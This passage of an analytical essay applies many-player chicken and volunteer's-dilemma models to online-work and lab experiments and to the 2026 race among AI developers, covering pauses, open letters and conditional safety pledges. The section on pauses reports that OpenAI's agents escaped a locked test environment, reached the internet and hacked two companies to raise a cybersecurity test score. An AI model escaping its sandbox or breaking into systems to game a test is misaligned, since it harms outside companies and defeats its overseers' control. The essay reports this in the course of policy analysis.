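Hillenbrand and colleagues tested how group size affects volunteering among people who did not know they were in an experiment. Workers on a German online labour platform rated 30 comments for hate speech and received €0.90. They then learned that their team needed one volunteer to rate another 30. If anyone volunteered, every member would receive a further €0.90. Workers knew how long the first batch had taken them, and that other workers usually needed between 7.5 and 15 minutes, so they had some idea of how their own cost of volunteering compared with that of others.

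Of the 2,142 workers who finished, 1,754 were in teams of 3, 30 or 300, and the rest decided alone. Among the solo workers, 68% did the work when that was the only way to earn the second €0.90, compared with 27% when there was no second payment.

These solo rates give a rough estimate of F. About 27% of workers were willing to work for nothing, so they had cost ratios of zero or less. About 32% refused even when their own bonus depended on it, so their ratios were above 1 and they were committed non-yielders at this price. The remaining 41% were in between. If their ratios were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the cutoff equation predicts the rates in the second column below. The third column uses the workers' average estimate of the chance that nobody else volunteers in place of the equilibrium chance.

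| Team size | Predicted in equilibrium | Predicted from workers' beliefs | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 43% | 51% |
| 30 | 27% | 39% | 55% |
| 300 | 27% | 39% | 53% |

Mistaken beliefs can explain part of the result. In the teams of 30 and 300, somebody else was practically certain to volunteer, but workers put the chance at only 70% and 71% on average. In teams of three, they put it at 61%, when the true chance was 76%. Players who followed a cutoff rule with these beliefs would volunteer only slightly less often in the larger teams, a difference that an experiment could easily miss.

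Cutoff behaviour does not explain why so many workers volunteered, or which ones did. In theory, a player who thinks it more likely that somebody else will yield should be less willing to yield. Hillenbrand and colleagues found that workers who thought it more likely that a teammate would volunteer were more willing to volunteer themselves. Among workers who were certain that a teammate would volunteer, 82% volunteered anyway in teams of three, 73% in teams of 30 and 62% in teams of 300. The solo workers' choices suggest that only about 27% should have.

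Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that workers who thought most others were volunteering did not want to look selfish to themselves or to the employer. Causation could also run the other way, since willing workers may assume others are like them. In that case, a worker's cost ratio is correlated with their beliefs about others, which the simple model rules out. Either way, being on a team seems to have made some people willing to do work they would not have done on their own without pay.

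This still fits a cutoff rule if the wish to help counts as a negative cost, but F then depends on the setting, and rates measured in one setting can't be applied to another. In a further experiment that supports this reading, Hillenbrand and colleagues told workers that the extra ratings served no purpose beyond the bonus, and team size did have a significant effect.

The evidence on costs is also mixed. Workers who found the task tiring, dull or upsetting were less likely to volunteer, but those who had taken longer on the first batch were not.

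Larger teams were much more likely to have at least one volunteer in this experiment. At the observed rates, nobody would volunteer in about 11% of teams of three and in practically no team of 30. But larger teams also duplicated work, with around 158 volunteers in a team of 300 that needed one.

### When the number of players is hidden

Hillenbrand and Winter hid the number of players, rather than their costs, from some participants. In a laboratory in Bonn, 438 people each made one decision. Everyone in a group received €10 if anybody volunteered, and volunteering cost €4 in some sessions and €5 in others. Some participants knew that their group had three members, some knew only that it was equally likely to have two, three or four, and the rest knew only that it was equally likely to have one, three or five. Participants set their own probability of volunteering by choosing how many of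 100 balls in a virtual urn should be blue.

| Possible group sizes | Predicted rate (cost €4 / €5) | Observed rate, both costs | Implied chance that nobody volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36% / 29% | 41% | 0.21 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 39% / 31% | 53% | 0.12 |
| 1, 3 or 5 | 58% / 39% | 61% | 0.15 |

Uncertainty increased volunteering, as predicted, but most of the rise came as soon as there was any uncertainty. The theory instead predicts a small rise from the first row to the second and a large one from the second to the third. The €1 difference in cost had no detectable effect.

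Only 7% of participants chose a probability within five percentage points of the equilibrium prediction, and about 45% did not randomise at all, choosing either 0 or 100 blue balls. The share who refused outright by choosing 0 was 32% when the group size was known, 22% in the middle condition and 11% in the last. Many people who look like committed non-yielders in one version of a game would therefore probably yield in another, so counting refusals in a single game can overstate z, the true share of committed non-yielders.

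Beliefs again had the wrong effect. Participants who thought it more likely that nobody else would volunteer were less willing to do so themselves.

The effect of uncertainty did not carry over to online work. In an earlier run of the team experiment, with almost 2,800 workers, Hillenbrand and colleagues found no difference between workers who were told the exact size of their team and those who were left unsure of it.

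### A race between two people

Two experiments from 2026 use a simplified AI development race. This game differs from chicken, so the experiments are useful here mainly for measuring how much recklessness varies.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 340 people completed races in pairs. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. A player also earned 1.4 more points in that round by choosing unsafe development, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

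The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the players split them if they tied. Only a winner could then lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

This game has no shared catastrophe, so a player's caution does not protect the rival. Unlike in chicken, yielding is not the best response to a reckless rival. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player who is always safe loses the race and earns about 5 points over nine rounds, while one who is also always unsafe earns about 7 on average, even with a maximum risk of 90%.

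Participants behaved as the theory predicts. The most consistent result was that the odds of a participant choosing unsafe roughly doubled if the rival had chosen unsafe in the previous round. People chose unsafe more often when the maximum risk was 10% than when it was higher, but they did not distinguish between 60% and 90%.

The finding in the paper's title is less secure. After a round in which both players had played safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. But after participants had themselves chosen unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. The analysis was exploratory, and the effect of falling behind was not statistically significant when participants' first choices were left out.

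Before the race, participants also chose among gambles, a standard test of appetite for risk. Their choices did not predict how often they developed unsafely. If this holds more widely, one cannot estimate F for a contest from players' general attitudes to risk and would have to observe them in similar contests.

### How widely do people and models differ?

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran the same two-player race with seven language models, recording 60 players for each, and compared the results with the human data. The table shows how often each group chose unsafe development in the first five rounds.

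| Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The averages don't show how much individual players differed. At every level of risk, some people were almost always safe, some were almost always unsafe, and many fell in between. Copies of the same model behaved much more alike. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among people, but every Claude Opus 5 player fell into one of two.

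Claude Opus 5 came closest to following a cutoff rule. It chose the unsafe option nearly every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. The human participants did not switch as sharply.

For a distribution like F, the outcome therefore depends on whether players use the same model or different ones. Suppose, for illustration, that three players press on at the rates in the table. If each picks one of the seven models at random, all three press on about 14% of the time. If all three use the same randomly picked model, this rises to about 23%, although the average rate for a single player is unchanged.

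Knowing which model a rival uses may still reveal little about the rival's type. Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive to the prompt, using six levels from very cautious to very bold. Changing the description from very cautious to very bold raised the rate of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore set much of a model's apparent resolve, and rivals may not see the prompt.

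Two of the models also raced in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as groups grew. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these races do not isolate the effect of group size.

It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time.

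### What these experiments leave open

In all three volunteering experiments, only one player had to yield, and people chose without seeing what others did. These experiments therefore provide no evidence on whether yielding collapses when several players must yield, or on how a group behaves while it waits. In the races, players could watch one another but faced no shared catastrophe.

None of the five experiments planted players who would never yield, as Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer did in two-person bargaining, so they don't test the prediction that ordinary players yield more often to make up for such rivals. A direct test would put programmed non-yielders into groups of different sizes, tell the other players what share are non-yielders but not which ones, and vary how many players must yield. The workers' response to their teammates suggests that the prediction could fail if people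 yield because they expect others to. Telling them that some players never will could then make them yield less.

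## What do the models say about AI developers as they multiply?

The formulas for chicken apply to AI developers only if their race is a game of chicken. Journalists more often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever a rival does, so the rival's resolve would hardly matter.

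Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the payoffs behind this view in *Against racing to AGI* and then dispute them. They argue that advocates of racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most cognitive tasks, overestimate the prize. They also argue that these advocates overlook that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race.

### Which game are developers playing?

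Suppose two developers must each decide whether to build a powerful AI system that might escape control. Building counts as pressing on and holding back as yielding. A developer gets 1 for winning the race, −1 for losing it, −9 in a catastrophe, and 0 if neither builds. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first. Let a be the risk of catastrophe when one developer builds alone, and b the risk when both race.

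| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −1 − 8a |
| **Build** | 1 − 10a | −9b |

If a race is no more dangerous than one developer building alone (a = b), the game is never chicken. A developer whose rival builds gets −9a by building too and −1 − 8a by holding back, so it prefers to build. When the risk is below 10%, it also prefers to build if the rival holds back, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When the risk is above 10%, it prefers to hold back if the rival does, so the game is a stag hunt, in which both can hold back as long as each trusts the other to do so.

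Chicken appears when racing together is sufficiently more dangerous than building alone. A developer must want to build if its rival holds back, which requires a to be below 10%, and to hold back if its rival builds, which requires

b > (1 + 8a)/9.

If a lone builder would run a 5% risk, the game is chicken when the risk from racing together exceeds about 16%. A gap this large is plausible if rivals cut safety to get ahead, as they do in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but less plausible if the danger comes mainly from technical problems that a lone builder would face too.

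Developers in the same race may be playing different games if they disagree about b. With a at 5%, a developer builds if it thinks the chance of its rival building is at most 0.5/(9b − 0.9). This threshold is the counterpart of the cost ratio, and it is 0.56 for a developer that puts b at 20%, 0.28 at 30% and 0.14 at 50%. A developer that puts b at 12% builds whatever it expects its rival to do, so it is a committed non-yielder, although it fears catastrophe as much as the others do. Its rivals cannot see its estimate of b, and it may not act on the estimate it states publicly.

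Fear of losing has a similar effect. If losing the race is worth −3 instead of −1, the game becomes chicken only when b exceeds 29%. If losing is as bad as catastrophe, a developer never holds back when a rival builds, however dangerous the race is.

### What does one more developer add?

With more than two developers, each must consider how much risk it would add by joining the others. Suppose m developers would be building, including this one. Joining gives it a 1/m chance of getting 1 rather than −1, which is worth 2/m if there is no catastrophe. Any risk it adds turns a lost race into a catastrophe, at a cost of 8. If at least one other developer builds, it therefore holds back when

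8 × (risk it adds) > (2/m) × (1 − total risk).

When the total risk is 30%, a developer in a race of two holds back if it would add more than 8.8 percentage points. In a race of ten, that threshold falls to 1.8 points because the developer's chance of winning is smaller.

The number of developers matters much less than how the risk accumulates. Suppose there are ten developers and each one that builds adds three percentage points to the risk. Six will build, for a total risk of 18%, and four will hold back, because a seventh would lose more from the extra danger than it would gain from a one-in-seven chance of winning. With twenty developers, six would still build and the risk would be the same, provided that they could settle which six. This is a form of chicken, because each developer would rather be one of the six, who expect a payoff of −2.2, than one of the others, who expect −2.4. If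 resolve is hidden and too many developers build because they expect the others to stay out, each extra builder adds another three points.

If the danger instead comes from the close contest between the two leaders, a tenth developer adds almost nothing to the risk, so it builds. The leaders may still be playing chicken with each other, but the tenth developer is not part of their game.

### How many developers must hold back?

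One developer yielding is rarely enough for a pause, because the others keep working. EM360Tech reports Anthropic's position that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to take part, with agreed rules on when it starts, when it ends and who checks compliance. So k, the number of developers that must yield, is well above 1. It can still be less than n, the total number of developers, because a developer far behind the frontier can continue for some time without doing anything dangerous.

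The length of the pause determines k. Suppose danger begins just beyond the leader's current level, and four other developers are 2, 5, 10 and 20 months behind. The leader can pause alone for one month without anyone else reaching that level. A three-month pause requires two developers to hold back, including the leader, a six-month pause requires three, and a one-year pause requires four. New developers who start just behind the leader increase the number who must hold back for a pause of the same length, while those who start far behind don't affect a short pause.

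Other kinds of restraint require different numbers:

- If one developer pays for safety research and publishes a method that everyone can use cheaply, k is 1. This is a volunteer's dilemma, and an added developer may help because it might be the one willing to pay. If the method slows its users down, k rises again, because each of them must accept the delay.
- If developers agree not to release a system that could help people build weapons, every developer that has such a system must comply, so k equals the number of these developers.
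- If a slower pace by any one developer lowers the danger a little, there is no single k. When every yielder removes the same amount of risk, each developer can decide without guessing what the others will do, and the game is no longer chicken.

A long pause is close to the case in which every developer must yield. Adding developers does the most harm in that case, because any one of them may be committed to not yielding.

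#### Entrants who differ from the incumbents

Newcomers may be less willing to hold back than developers already in the race. A firm that thinks the danger is small is more likely to enter. A newcomer that pauses may also lose its only chance of catching up, while an established firm can keep selling its existing products.

If every developer must hold back, an entrant that may well be committed to going ahead makes failure much more likely. Two incumbents who each have a 0.1 chance of being committed fail at least 19% of the time. Adding a third developer like them raises that minimum to 27%, while adding one with a 0.5 chance of being committed instead raises it to about 60%.

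If only one developer needs to yield, the effect of adding a third depends on whether the two incumbents recognise its type. With private cost ratios spread evenly from 0 to 1, an entrant like the incumbents lowers P slightly, from 0.25 to 0.24. If everyone knows the entrant will never yield, P stays at 0.25, because the incumbents do not rely on it to yield. But if they mistake this entrant for one like themselves, both lower their cutoffs from 0.5 to 0.38, and P rises to 0.38.

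### What do models of the AI race find?

#### Speed and safety from the same budget

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

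The model also has a critical market size, above which the expected value of achieving AGI becomes negative but firms keep racing. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, Dziuda explained that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe even if it stayed out of the race, so it may as well try to win. The same is true in the two-player game above. If a is 5% and b is 12%, even the winner of a race between the two expects −0.2, yet each still prefers to build if its rival does.

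Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but its effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make a market with few firms safer, because the firms can spend more on safety as well as capability. Limiting computing power could therefore raise the risk in a small market.

In the race model, if a firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, because they need less speed to keep up. In chicken, by contrast, a player that is sure to yield gives its rivals a reason to press on. If the race model describes AI development better than chicken does, a reputation for recklessness brings no concessions and only makes rivals hurry.

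#### When waiting changes nothing

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who each choose when to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I and, if the system is safe, gains its value V. The system is safe with probability π, and otherwise both players suffer damage D. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I
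the other player: −(1 − π)D.

The expected damage appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Each player prefers to go first once V exceeds I/π, however large D is. For example, if π is 0.9, I is 1 and D is 100, players compete to deploy once V exceeds 1.1, although deployment is worth the risk only when V exceeds 12.2. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If D is 1,000, the region runs from 1.1 to 112.

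This result assumes that if the player waited, the rival would deploy an equally dangerous system at the same moment. If waiting instead lowers the risk by just one percentage point, perhaps because the rival uses the time for testing, the value at which players compete to deploy doubles to 2.2 with D at 100 and rises to 12.2 with D at 1,000. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters again once one player's restraint makes it less likely, which must also be true for the game to be chicken.

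If a player believes that its own system is safer than its rival's, D has the opposite effect. Tan calls the extra incentive to deploy the "saviour premium", equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two systems' probabilities of being safe. When D is 100 and the difference is one percentage point, the premium is 1. This covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy first even if AGI had no other value. A developer that greatly fears catastrophe may therefore be among the least willing to yield if it trusts itself more than its rivals.

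Tan mentions a different result by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who model two players choosing before the race begins. In their model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first, much as the prisoner's dilemma above becomes a stag hunt.

Tan does not solve the game for more than two players, but argues that the damage would still cancel whenever a player compared leading with following. The assumption behind the cancellation also becomes more realistic in a larger group, where a developer's own waiting is likely to achieve less. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of waiting when this developer does, the chance that nine rivals all wait is only 39%.

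#### One unsafe racer is enough

An older model by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy successful strategies instead of calculating the best one. Safe teams move at speed 1 and unsafe teams at a higher speed, s. An unsafe team loses everything with probability p. When the prize is large and close, teams as a whole do better by being safe if p exceeds 1 − 1/s. But safe behaviour spreads among groups of N racing teams only if

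p > 1 − 1/(s × N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)).

When s is 1.5, the first threshold is 0.33 for any number of teams. The second is 0.78 for two teams, 0.94 for five and 0.98 for ten. Between the thresholds, teams learn to be unsafe even though they would do better if all were safe. Han and colleagues explain that this range widens as teams are added because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins. In the main model only unsafe teams suffer the setback, but the thresholds are the same if everyone in the race shares it.

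#### Where private information is missing

More developers can make a race more dangerous, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and Han and colleagues. Tan argues only that the damage would still cancel with more players. None of the three models shows what difference hidden resolve would make. Tan's players know each other's payoffs, and the paper discusses uncertainty about a rival's progress without modeling it. The teams in Han and colleagues' model follow simple rules and have no private types. The abstract by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues attributes the risk to market structure, resources and institutions, and does not mention private information.

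The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues include private information, but it concerns capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* includes a hidden type that never stops, but has only two firms. The calculations for many-player chicken combine hidden resolve with many players, but leave out most of what makes AI development a race.

### What could developers learn about one another in 2026?

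A public act is evidence of resolve only if cautious and reckless developers differ in how likely they are to perform it. Suppose a developer has a 0.2 chance of being reckless, and that 90% of cautious developers and 60% of reckless ones would call for a slowdown. If the developer makes the call, the chance that it is reckless falls only to 0.14. If it stays silent, the chance rises to 0.5, so silence is the stronger evidence. Now suppose that half of cautious developers and 5% of reckless ones would stop work at their own expense. A developer that stops then has only a 0.02 chance of being reckless.

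#### Statements

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if this became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Willison (2026) later put the number of signatories at 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

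OpenAI endorsed the letter in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company said that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work. Neither the letter nor the endorsement obliges any company to slow down, so a reckless developer could also endorse the letter while giving up little. The signatures are more informative about the employees. A company whose researchers would leave if it took too great a risk has more to lose by pressing on, but signing the letter did not commit anyone to leave.

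In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing for a slower pace and industry regulation. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Its rivals cannot tell from the essay whether Anthropic wants to slow everyone down because it fears the danger or because it wants to keep its lead.

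The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues provides another reason for firms to favour regulation. Common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up, so a firm that would never slow down alone might sincerely want a law that slowed everyone. Support for such a law is therefore evidence that a firm would yield if others did, but little evidence of whether it would yield if they did not, which is what its rivals need to know when k is 1.

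Amodei (2026) became more specific in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had already taken. One proposal is a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that help build their successors, and Anthropic already applies a 14-day version internally, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026).

The internal rule is a better signal than the essay because it delays Anthropic whether or not anyone else adopts it. But 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for everybody. Anthropic may be willing to accept a longer delay if its rivals have to do the same, or it may have started with a short trial. A reckless developer with a comfortable lead could also accept a 14-day delay.

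Major developers supported the September call, White (2026) reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. The November proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Support may have faded because the proposals would burden developers more than a general call, as one would expect if some of the earlier agreement was cheap talk. Another possibility is that critics wanted a slowdown but disliked this way of getting one.

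#### Pauses

OpenAI has paused some of its own work. In July 2026 it revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

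OpenAI lost time and computing power during these pauses and did not wait for its rivals to stop too, so the pauses are stronger evidence of caution than any of the statements. But a developer whose agents are breaking into other companies might stop even if it cared nothing for the shared danger, because it risks lawsuits and lost customers. The pauses show that OpenAI will interrupt training to regain control of a model, but both ended before a competitor was likely to overtake it, so they don't show that it would let that happen.

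Tan predicts that "warning shots", or limited disasters, will not deter developers because the winner would still take everything. The July breach interrupted one developer and led Altman to say that society might need time to adapt, but it did not end the race. This is consistent with Tan's prediction, although a warning shot can evidently change behaviour for a while.

#### Promises that depend on rivals

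A developer can make its promise to hold back conditional on others doing the same. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause accurately reflects the developer's incentives and gives rivals a reason not to defect. But a reckless developer would readily adopt one too, because it expects to be released from its promise.

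If every developer used the clause whenever it applied, a single non-yielder would release the rest. Suppose a pause needs four of five developers to hold back, and each has a 0.1 chance of being a committed non-yielder. With unconditional promises, the pause fails at least 8% of the time, because two or more developers are committed that often. With conditional promises, it fails whenever any developer is committed, which happens 41% of the time. But the clause also stops an ordinary developer from free-riding on the other four, since its own defection would release them too. The clause is therefore most useful among developers who are almost certainly willing to yield.

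#### China and open-weight models

American developers often justify speed by pointing to China. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They also note that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they can count planes or missiles. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but a leader can say this without committing to anything, so such slogans reveal little about how much risk either government would accept.

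A mistaken belief about China matters most if both sides must yield to avoid catastrophe. Consider an American developer with a cost ratio of 0.3 that thinks its Chinese rival has an 80% chance of never yielding and a 20% chance of yielding. If one yielder were enough, the American developer would yield, because an 80% risk of catastrophe is far above what it will accept. If both must yield, it presses on, because yielding has only a 20% chance of helping. When a pause needs both countries, exaggerating a rival's determination to race can therefore cause a race.

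Once a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the developer cannot stop others from using or modifying it. The release is a visible commitment about that model, but the developer may still decide not to train or publish the next one. A release also does not show that the developer is reckless, because a cautious developer may publish weights so that outsiders can study them.

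The views of closed developers are just as hard to interpret. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign an open letter on open-weight models, and that Amodei warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks while denying that the company had ever sought a ban. Either fear of misuse or a wish for less competition would explain this position. Open weights make it easier for new developers to enter, so a restriction on a dangerous capability has to bind more developers.

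### Can competition make developers safer?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI firms to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, because safety is hard to separate from product quality. Customers avoid a system that deletes their files or leaks their data. But the paper also argues that firms neglect the research needed to prevent rare catastrophes. A firm may never have had a catastrophe that would reveal this neglect to its customers.

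*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* describes a simple two-player model in which competition produces a race for safety, and then replaces some of its less realistic assumptions. The general point follows from comparing two equally safe rivals. Cutting safety a little pays only if

(relative rise in the chance of winning) × (share of value lost if the rival wins) > relative fall in the chance of a safe outcome.

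Suppose a cut to safety would raise a developer's chance of winning by 10% and lower its chance of a safe outcome by 5%. If the developer places no value on a safe victory by its rival, the cut is worthwhile, because 10% exceeds 5%. If it values the rival's victory 80% as much as its own, the gain from winning more often shrinks to 2%, which is less than the 5% loss. Developers who mostly share one another's aims therefore have much less reason to race, even when there are many of them, and their private opinions of their rivals matter as much as their opinions of the danger.

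A new developer can also help if it is unusually cautious. UChicago Harris reports that, in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a public project that put safety ahead of speed could provide a safer route to AGI and make private firms more cautious. The project would need enough resources to have a real chance of winning, since rivals could ignore one that was far behind.

In a many-player game of chicken, adding a player that is sure to yield removes the danger if only one player has to yield. But if every player has to yield, the danger remains as long as any existing player refuses.
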